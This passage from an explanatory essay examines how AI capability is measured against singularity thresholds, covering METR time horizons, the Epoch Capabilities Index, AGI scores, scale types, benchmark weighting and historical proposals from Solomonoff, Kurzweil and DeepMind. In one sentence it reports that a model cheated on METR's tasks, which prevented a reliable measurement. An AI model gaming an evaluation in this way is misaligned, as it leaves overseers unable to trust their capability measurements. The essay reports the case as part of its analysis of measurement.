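where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and s is the steepness. This has the same form as the ECI formula, except that a stopwatch now supplies the difficulty. Take an agent with a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 1. Its predicted chance of success is 73% on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task, 27% on a four-hour task and 12% on an eight-hour task. If people want success 80% of the time, the horizon of the same agent falls to about 46 minutes, so a threshold has to specify the success rate as well as the length.

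The horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work alone. The agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% describes success across tasks of a given length, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

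METR soon ran short of long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The next month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger collection as "nearly saturated". That spring METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, and METR called the result the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. In June METR could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated. Longer tasks alone would not solve the problem of cheating, since an automatic score is useful only if an agent has to do the task to earn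 it.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. The title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and tasks that cannot be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful tests bears directly on recursive self-improvement, because deciding what is worth testing is part of AI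 research.

### How far to trust the human times

A time horizon can only be as accurate as the human times behind it. METR had few human attempts at some tasks and no successful ones at others. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that taking account of people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then really be 7 hours or 37.

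This error has a limited effect on the estimated date of a threshold. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If horizons double every seven months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date by about eight months either way, and by less if they double faster. The error would matter more to a company subject to a rule with a 16-hour threshold, because the company would need to know whether its model was above or below it.

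The formula also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time they take humans rises. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so equal steps along the scale may not be equal gains.

A larger gap separates METR's tasks from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the time horizons that benchmarks imply with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, which is possible because the two measures have risen together. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. By this method, the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80%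 success rate on 1 September 2026. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal data was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. A fairer comparison, using the ECI scores of the models the companies had assessed, still gives a ratio of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself, because the ECI estimates a horizon only indirectly and staff may ask an AI for things that nobody could do, an objection that Naam also discusses. But METR's account of its method gives good reasons to expect a large gap. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a company's code, so the times reflect how long a new recruit or a freelancer would take. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. A horizon of 16 hours therefore applies to well-specified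 technical tasks. A threshold meant to show that AI had taken over research would need figures from research as companies do it.

### Where people fall on each scale

The AGI score is the only one of the three measures with a built-in human level. A score of 100% represents one well-educated adult, and Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. Because the scale ends at 100%, it could mark the arrival of AGI but could not register Good's ultraintelligent machine. GPT-5 already received all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, and a model that solves problems mathematicians have failed to solve for decades can score no higher in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

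The ECI has no human level, because Epoch anchored it to two AI models. Researchers could try to add one by having people take some of the benchmarks, but they would have to decide which people. Few individuals could do well on Humanity's Last Exam, because its questions cover many specialities, while a team with an expert in every subject might do very well. The result would also depend on which benchmarks people took. The formula has only one difficulty number for each benchmark, but people may find easy what models find hard, as they do with the ARC puzzles.

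The ECI could keep rising above the human level as long as someone can write and mark tests that no person can pass. Unsolved problems are one source of such tests, and Epoch has a collection called FrontierMath: Open Problems. A proof can be much easier to check than to find, so people can mark answers they could not have produced. Such tests are harder to find outside mathematics and programming.

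METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a human expert. People, like AI systems, fail more often at longer tasks, so a length such as a month or a working lifetime cannot simply be taken as the human level. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead defines the horizon as the task length at which the success rates of AI and people cross. By this definition, the horizon of Claude 4.5 Opus is more than 800,000 years, but it would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as the people METR paid. That assumption moves the estimated date at which AI reaches the human level much less, from early to late 2026.

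The ordinary 50% horizon has no maximum either. It could become infinite while the AI's ability stayed finite, if the success rate stopped falling as tasks got longer and levelled off above 50%. As with Hutter's relabelled chess scale, the infinity would come from the choice of units. In practice, measurement is limited by what people can do and how long METR can pay them to do it. Timing three experts on a month-long task takes three months of skilled work, and a task that no person can complete can't be placed on the scale because it has no human completion time.

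## What a number on a capability scale can mean

On a graph against release date, the ECI of the best AI models rises in a nearly straight line, while their time horizon curves sharply upwards. Yet both measures rank the models in mostly the same order. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, calls the two graphs essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If so, whether AI progress looks steady or explosive depends on which measure people plot.

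### Order, distance and proportion

An ordinal scale ranks things without showing how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race are an example, since the winner may beat the runner-up by a hundredth of a second while the runner-up beats the third-place finisher by a minute.

An interval scale also gives meaningful differences. The rise from 20°C to 30°C is half the rise from 100°C to 120°C, in Fahrenheit as well as Celsius. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

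A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is a multiple of another. A 20-kilogram suitcase weighs twice as much as a 10-kilogram one, and the ratio is the same in pounds. Exponential growth requires a ratio scale, because it means growth by the same percentage in every period.

### Why the distances are unreliable

A count of correct answers is on a ratio scale, since six right answers are 50% more than four. But a student who gets six out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. Lewis separates two inferences, one from the score to whatever the test measures and one from that to the ability people care about. If both links are positive correlations, the higher scorer is probably better, but working out how much better requires both links to be almost as exact as a physical law. Sprint times come close to meeting this requirement, since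 someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. In football, a stopwatch measures a player's speed exactly, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at the game.

A higher score on an AI benchmark does not by itself show how broadly a model has improved. In *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, Vaintrob gives the example of FrontierMath, which has 300 problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solutions. The new model may be much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

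Chess has a much better measure, but the shape of progress still depends on the scale. Elo ratings come from a model that gives each player a strength, where the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Strength is on a ratio scale, so a player with zero strength would always lose, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against any opponent. The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. If a chess program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its strength grows exponentially, by about 78% a year. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that papers describing progress in computer chess as merely linear could equally have called it exponential.

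Neither number has to match what people mean by skill. The best chess programs never lose to a person, so their odds of winning have no limit. But Lewis is reluctant to call them infinitely better at chess, because much of their advantage comes from avoiding clear mistakes.

The time horizon is a length of time, so it has a true zero and its ratios are meaningful. By Lewis's figures, the 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, this 426-minute gain would be more progress than all that came before it, starting from the first computers. Estimates of such long horizons are very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the same step is only about 40% as large as all the progress before it. But the same odd result follows whenever the horizon more than doubles, as it also did between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5.

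Taking the logarithm of a scale changes the relative sizes of its steps, while changing its unit or zero does not. The step from 293 to 719 minutes is larger in minutes than the step from 1 to 293, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2.

Lewis prefers the logarithm because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them, so an AI system improving at a constant rate would show exponential growth in its horizon. Someone interested in economic output could still defend using hours, since employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis accepts that the choice between the two is a matter of interpretation. This doesn't establish that the horizon exaggerates progress, but it does mean that the shape of progress can't be read directly from the graph.

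The ECI has no true zero, and it also falls short as an interval scale because its intervals depend on the S-shaped curve in Epoch AI's formula, which the data hardly favour over a straight line. With a steepness of 1, the curve counts a rise in score from 88% to 95% as one unit of capability, the same as a rise from 27% to 50%. On a straight line, the first rise would count for less than a third as much as the second. Lewis cites a test in which the curve and a straight line with flat ends each explained between 86% and 87% of the variation in scores.

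The choice of curve makes little difference to the broad trend in the ECI, as Lewis concedes. The benchmarks may matter more. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at about the time developers introduced models trained to reason at length. The newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so the ECI's acceleration in 2024 could come partly from the tests. The time horizon also began to grow faster at a similar point, but METR's collection switches at that point from one set of tasks to another that probably separates models more sharply. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could have produced the same data.

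Whether growth is exponential matters most when the definition of the singularity requires it. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) described the singularity as the point at which a machine that can redesign itself begins to grow exponentially in intelligence. Walsh observed that whether growth is exponential depends entirely on the scale, since exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale, but set the difficulty aside by assuming an "appropriate and reasonable scale". Without a reason to prefer a particular scale, Walsh's definition cannot be used to date the singularity.

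### What a cut-off needs

A level threshold requires much less of a scale. Suppose developers release four models, one a year, with time horizons of one, two, four and eight hours. The table gives each horizon in hours, as a number of doublings, and on a third scale that never reaches 1.

| Model | Hours (h) | Doublings (log₂ h) | 1 − 1/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
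| D | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, stays steady in doublings and slows down on the last scale, but all three scales put the models in the same order. A threshold of 4 hours becomes 2 doublings, or 0.75 on the last scale, and model C is the first to reach it on all three. Any relabelling that preserves the order moves the threshold along with the scores, so a threshold for the level of capability needs only an ordinal scale. Parties who disagree about whether AI is accelerating can still agree that a model has reached the threshold.

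They need more than a ranking to say how far away the threshold is. If a government wants a warning when a model reaches 80% of the threshold, the warning would come at 3.2 hours on the scale of hours, about 3 hours on the scale of doublings, and 2.5 hours on the third scale. Forecasts differ even more. If the score rises by as much the following year as it did from C to D, the next model will have a horizon of 12 hours according to the first scale and 16 hours according to the second. On the third scale, it will score exactly 1, which corresponds to an infinite horizon.

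A growth threshold, which is a condition on how fast capability feeds its own growth, also needs more than an order, because it compares the sizes of successive improvements. (Some measures do agree on whether growth would become infinite even when they disagree about its shape.)

### Weights can change the order

When capability has several parts, people can disagree about which system ranks higher. For example, suppose the threshold is 55 and there are two hypothetical systems. System X scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training has ended. System Y scores 60 in mathematics and 55 in continual learning.

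| Weighting | Score of X | Score of Y | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count equally | (90 + 30) / 2 = 60 | (60 + 55) / 2 = 57.5 | X and Y |
| Continual learning counts double | (90 + 2 × 30) / 3 = 50 | (60 + 2 × 55) / 3 ≈ 56.7 | Y |

Y passes whatever the weights, while X passes only if mathematics carries at least 42% of the total. Doubling the weight of continual learning also puts Y ahead of X. Relabelling a single scale could not change their order, so the choice of weights matters more than the choice of unit. Similarly, the choice of a reference machine for universal intelligence can change which of two agents scores higher.

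GPT-5 was a real system somewhat like X. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* replaces their plain average with a measure that penalises such gaps, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%. Whether GPT-5 would pass a 50% threshold therefore depends on how much the scoring method allows strengths to compensate for weaknesses. Vaintrob doubts that a system with excellent logic and a bad memory can be truly ranked against one with the opposite profile.

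One way around the problem is to set a separate minimum for each ability. This removes the need for weights, but people then have to choose which abilities to include and a cut-off for each. Another is to choose weights that suit the threshold's purpose. If the threshold is meant to show that AI can take over AI research, each ability should be weighted by how much it contributes to that research. Choosing the weights then becomes a factual question, though nobody has a good answer yet.

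The weights sometimes matter a great deal in existing comparisons. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined a public leaderboard that ranked 4,576 openly available language models on six benchmarks. When they weighted the benchmarks at random, the model in first place changed 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark. Two of the six benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, so equal weights in effect counted one ability twice. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which scores how models affect people's well-being, also found that parts of its ranking changed with the weights. Leaving out either of two component tests reversed the order of two models on the positive criteria.

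Other rankings are more stable when the weights change. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through interactive psychology experiments, produced the same ranking under four weightings when it averaged over all sessions. *StoreBench* (2026) has agents run an online shop and scores them on business results, reliability and continuity. Its top four models and its last-placed model kept their ranks under three weightings.

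Changing the weights of an index can change which models pass a fixed threshold, even if their ranking stays the same. If *StoreBench* had set a pass mark of 0.65, two of its seven models would have passed under the original weights, four with more weight on reliability, and none if only business results counted. The models' scores rose or fell together with each change. Anyone who revises the weights must therefore also revise the threshold and decide which of the old results the new value should preserve.

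### How far one factor can settle the order

Defenders of a single number can reply that systems like X are rare, because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and he proposed that a general factor, g, contributes to performance on all of them. To look for such a factor, researchers calculate which weighted combination of test scores captures the most variation between test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this combination typically captures 40–60% of the variation. When the factor is stronger, an overall score depends less on how the tests are weighted.

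In AI models the factor looks even stronger. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. The figure was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found a share of almost 70%.

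Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a leaderboard from July 2026 and found that one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation shared by its twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, and Zhu tried to predict the models' results on each of these from the other eleven. A plain average of the other eleven scores predicted these results well, explaining 77% of the variation.

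Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to establish that the share really fell. The shared trend is useful for dating the singularity, which depends on progress over years, but a single factor is less informative for a rule that restricts one current model and permits another. Such a rule depends on differences between models of the same age.

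Some results also suggest further factors. Burnell and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found three factors among 29 language models, and the largest accounted for only 33% of the shared variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a smaller second component of borderline statistical significance. Claude models tend to score high on it because it combines strength in agentic tasks with weakness in vision and mathematics. In Zhu's test, three factors explained 81% of the variation in the held-out results, compared with 77% for the plain average, but this small advantage appeared only with linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees.

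Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group had just four models, so this is weak evidence. Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has one dominant factor.

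A single factor is harder to defend when comparing AI with people. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to Epoch's data and replaces the single scale with four separate skills, because one difficulty number per benchmark cannot fit both people and AI. Lewis suggests that one axis works within each group because human brains are much alike, and so are language models, but the two groups differ. A general factor therefore gives the least support to a threshold for machines surpassing people. A new type of AI system could cause the same problem. So could an ability that the benchmarks leave out, because correlations between existing tests cannot reveal it.

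The factor justifies a rough ranking of today's language models, as long as the gaps between them are large. It cannot resolve close cases at the cut-off, where a few points may determine whether a company has to stop work.

### What people can settle by agreement

People can settle some of these choices by agreement. They can put the zero and the unit wherever they like, as Epoch did with the ECI, and they can agree on weights, much as a university decides how many marks each exam is worth. Everyone who then applies the rule to the same results gets the same number. But agreement cannot establish whether that number tracks whatever drives a singularity.

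The history of temperature shows the difference. Early thermometers had some of the same faults as AI tests. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people may want to measure. Neither liquid expands perfectly evenly, so mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree systematically. Scientists could have given everyone the same reading by declaring mercury the standard, but mercury would still have expanded unevenly. Lewis, citing Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, recounts that they reached a sound scale by repeatedly improving their theory and their instruments, each with the help of the other.

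Thermometers were useful for marking thresholds long before that. Under ordinary conditions, pure water always freezes at the same reading on a mercury thermometer. An alcohol thermometer may give a different reading, but that reading is also constant. Freezing is a real change, and to mark it people needed only an instrument that gave the same reading whenever it happened.

An AI index could in principle also mark a real change, even if its intervals were unreliable. An ECI of 200 would do so if runaway improvement began whenever a system reached that score, whichever company had built it. But if one system began improving this way at 180 because it was unusually good at designing experiments, while another at 220 did not, no ECI score would mark the change. Different weights might give a better index, but researchers would have to find them by observing what such systems did.

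Lewis notes that AI has very few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water for checking a scale. The singularity is of little help because it is supposed to happen only once, but AI researchers could use smaller, recurring events instead. Just as football analysts judge a statistic by how well it predicts winning, they could look for the scale weights that best predict how much of a laboratory's research its models can complete.

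## Levels of intelligence that have been named as the mark

There has been no past singularity to calibrate a scale against, so people who proposed a threshold have mostly compared machines with humans. They disagree about how many humans a machine should be compared with. Vinge set the threshold at a machine more intelligent than a human, and Good set it at one that far surpasses "any man however clever". Later proposals compare machines with a whole profession, with tens of thousands of experts working for a decade, or with everyone alive.

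Neither Good nor Vinge gave a number, but Good justified his level by arguing that such a machine could design better machines than people can. His argument also applies to machines that fall short of his definition, since one that designed AI slightly better than its makers could start the same chain of improvements while still being poor at law or poetry. Vinge's level is lower, and he expected a delay after it. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* opens by quoting Vinge's prediction that the human era will end "shortly after" people have the means to create superhuman intelligence.

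### From one expert to a profession

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985), one of the founders of the theory of algorithmic complexity, set out seven milestones:

- A: the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, where modern AI research began
- B: a general theory of problem solving
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself
- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read to solve problems
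- E: a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields for which people designed it
- F: a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community
- G: a machine with many times that capacity

Useful self-improvement comes before human-level ability on this list, so Solomonoff did not treat the human level as the start of the process. From E onwards, he compared machines with numbers of people. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were behind progress in computing, and treated ten thousand copies of the E machine as their equivalent. Building those copies should take little more than ten years.

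Solomonoff chose the computer science community because he credited it with the fall in the cost of computing, which was halving about every four years. Once the artificial community was as large as the human one, he expected the cost to halve every two years. F is therefore one of the few proposed levels that comes with a predicted change. But Solomonoff made the rate of progress proportional to the size of the combined community, so the rate would rise steadily, with no jump at ten thousand machines. It would be 10% higher with a thousand machines, 50% higher with five thousand, and twice as high with ten thousand.

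Solomonoff chose the value for G after his equations, assuming spending of ten million dollars a year, went to infinity about 11 years after F. He thought infinity "a bit high" and settled for growth of at least a hundredfold. To illustrate this, he imagined a century of science and technology, from relativity and the car to fusion bombs and the digital computer, reaching people in a single year.

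Solomonoff used hardware prices only to estimate dates. He guessed that a computer with the power of a human brain would cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand would cost 100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring that down to 100 million dollars in 2025. In an afterthought, he wrote that his price for one brain might be three to ten times too low, while his estimate of the machine size needed to match the community was too high by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, whereas scientists have to talk to each other. The second correction makes the head count a weaker measure, since ten thousand closely connected machines might do far more than ten thousand people.

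### Kurzweil's billion

Kurzweil gave the best-known number. On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, he dates the singularity to 2045 and predicts that the machine intelligence built that year will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today", where "today" means about 2005.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the arithmetic from the book:

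1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. With the world's population rounded up to ten billion, all human brains together perform 10²⁶.
2. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second.
3. People will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times a thousand dollars. A year's new computers will therefore perform 10³⁵ calculations a second.
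4. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives a billion.

Kurzweil's figure of a billion is thus the number of thousand-dollar computers that a trillion dollars would buy. He in effect picked the year in which a thousand dollars would buy the computing power of all humanity. If he had picked the year in which one dollar would buy as much, the same calculation would have given a trillion.

The result also depends on the estimate for one brain. Kurzweil mentions estimates a hundred times lower than his own, and Hutter thought several methods agreed on 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. But Kendiukhov cites a much wider range, with a median of 10¹⁹. The table keeps Kurzweil's forecast of 10³⁵ for the new machines and changes only the estimate for the brain.

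| Operations a second in one brain | Ten billion brains | New machines of 2045 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹³ (lowest in Kendiukhov's range) | 3 × 10²³ | about 300 billion |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 10²⁶ | 1 billion |
| 10¹⁹ (median) | 10²⁹ | 1 million |
| 10²⁵ (highest) | 10³⁵ | 1 |

At the highest estimate, the machines built in 2045 would only equal humanity.

The date of 2045 also depends on computing power per dollar doubling at a faster and faster rate. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2020. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would then take 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. At one doubling a year, the rate he gave for the time of writing, computing would reach that level in about 2053. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, which would delay it to about 2064 even if the 2020 forecast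 had been right.

The most serious weakness of the billionfold figure is that Kurzweil doesn't explain why the singularity would happen at that level. On his figures, a year's new hardware would already match all human brains in the early 2030s, but he judged that this would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the mid-2040s would bring a disruptive transformation if the early 2030s would not, and suggests that a billion might make more sense as an upper bound. Kurzweil's website also gives a different criterion, that technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. Nobody has shown that this would happen at a billion rather than at a thousand. Kurzweil also accepts that computing power is a poor measure of intelligence without suitable software, and he forecasts progress in software separately, based on the study of the brain.

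In his 2024 book, Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 but described the level differently. He predicts that by then people will merge with AI and extend their minds "many millions-fold". This measures the gain to each person's mind, whereas the earlier figure of a billion compared one year's machines with the whole human species. He changed the level this much without changing the date, so the level does little to determine the date.

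### Passing people or passing every number

Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machines become more intelligent than people, from a strong one, in which their intelligence goes to infinity. He tries in this way to avoid choosing a multiple of human intelligence as the threshold. The strong form doesn't require agreement on a multiple, and if it happens, every other kind of singularity has happened too.

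The weak form still matters in Kendiukhov's model because AI takes over the engineering once it equals people. Until then, people do the engineering, and AI improves exponentially because the rate depends on fixed human intelligence. Afterwards, the rate depends on AI's own rising intelligence. Kendiukhov illustrates this with processor speed standing in for intelligence. AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles its speed every 18 months, so the weak singularity arrives after about ten years and the strong one about 2.2 years later.

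A tenfold error in the human level would shift the first date by less than five years, so a poor estimate of the brain matters far less in this model than it does for Kurzweil's multiple. But Kendiukhov assumes that the regime changes at the human level, which is right only if whatever the measure counts also makes a good AI engineer. The weak form also does not guarantee the strong one. Kendiukhov shows that if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, AI surpasses people but never reaches infinite intelligence.

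### Percentiles and expert teams

Researchers at Google DeepMind have preferred to grade systems in steps. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rated performance by comparison with people and separated it from generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the cut-offs for the upper levels:

- Competent: the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: the 90th percentile
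- Virtuoso: the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than all humans

Systems below these cut-offs are "emerging". To count as general, a system must reach the level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached the "virtuoso" level at one task, while language models from about 2024 were "emerging" AGI.

The levels describe progress towards AGI, so using them to mark the singularity means choosing one. "Superhuman" is the obvious candidate, but a system that narrowly beats the best person at everything gets the same percentile as one that is vastly better, so the scale cannot show whether a system meets the "far" in Good's definition. At lower levels, the percentile depends on who counts as skilled. A chess program at the median of tournament players is much stronger than one at the median of everyone who knows the rules.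 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls for a more exact link between percentiles and levels, and notes that there is no established procedure for changing the levels or the choice of tests.

A successor from March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), is more specific about which people AI systems should be compared with. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system would get a profile showing its percentile in each faculty, so strength in one cannot hide weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues single out two profiles, one above the median in all ten faculties and the other at the 99th percentile in all ten.

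Both are more demanding than they look. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share is larger, but it is still below half. There may be nobody in the sample who reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. That level combines different people's strengths, much like the team of specialists that could do well on Humanity's Last Exam. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They also found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition.

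*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the work of a third DeepMind group, with both Legg and Hutter among its co-authors, places AGI at roughly the level of the median person. Like Solomonoff, the group measured superintelligence against a number of people comparable to a research field. An artificial superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. It should also be perhaps ten times faster, and must achieve this across virtually all fields of human activity.

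The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010. Without that condition, the human level would rise with people's tools, and people could in principle match any superintelligence by building one first. Fixing the year solves this problem, but no one can test the standard directly because nobody will assemble such a team. A partial substitute is to test AI on problems that whole fields have failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results on such problems, including a finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. These results show AI outperforming a research field in parts of mathematics, but the group's definition covers nearly everything people do.

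Genewein and colleagues do not think an exact value is necessary. The scale of universal intelligence is continuous, and they need only a clear gap between AGI and superintelligence to discuss how one might lead to the other. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but a rule that takes effect at a threshold would need a specific value. They also considered defining a system as superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. This would set the threshold at a natural limit instead of basing it on the size of a team. They rejected this definition partly because it might set the bar much higher, if people with AI tools can keep contributing far into the superhuman range.

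Two further scales, both modelled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by energy use, include self-improvement in their criteria. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) classes a system as AGI when it sustains improvement without human help (κ > 0) across varied sets of tests. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves level 5 for systems that keep improving themselves and also beat teams of experts in every family of tests.

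The second scale measures a system's lead over experts in standard errors, with 2 as the suggested minimum. This tests whether a difference exists, not how large it is. Suppose a system beats the experts by one point on average, and the gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, the lead is 1 / (10/√100) = 1 standard error, and the system fails. With 400 tasks, the lead is 2, and the same system passes. The condition on κ has a better foundation, because zero separates systems that improve themselves from systems that do not. But the condition does not distinguish very slow self-improvement from explosive self-improvement.

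### A formula that gives a probability

The most literal attempt to attach a number to the singularity produced no level at all. Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, set out to replace opinions with an objective metric. They chose nine classes of ability, including learning, creativity and reasoning, and seven successes of AI:

- the chess victory of Deep Blue
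- a DeepMind program's unexpected strategy in the video game Breakout
- the Go victory of AlphaGo
- the success of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself
- the poker victory of Libratus
- a computer proof of the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra
- the victory of IBM's Watson in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

For each class, they updated a probability after each success with Bayes' rule:

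P(h|e) = P(e|h)P(h) / [P(e|h)P(h) + P(e|¬h)P(¬h)]

Here h is the hypothesis, e is the evidence and ¬h means the hypothesis is false. The nine final values average 0.834, and Lara and colleagues conclude that there is an 83% chance that AGI "will come true". They add that the figure does not imply a date.

A probability of this kind measures how confident someone should be that AGI will come, not how intelligent any machine is. If it rose to 1, AGI would be certain but might still be a century away. The figure could also rise without any new AI, if Lara and colleagues added an old success they had left out.

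The inputs are also opinions. In the first class, the ability to combine simpler forms of intelligence into a higher one, AlphaGo raises the probability from 0.75 to 0.923. The odds rise from 3 to 1 to 12 to 1, so the evidence must be four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Lara and colleagues assigned the probabilities behind that ratio, which nobody measured. They gave a starting probability of 50% to any ability that no law of logic or nature rules out, and two classes stayed there because none of the successes bore on them. Since they included no failures, the evidence was bound to favour AGI.

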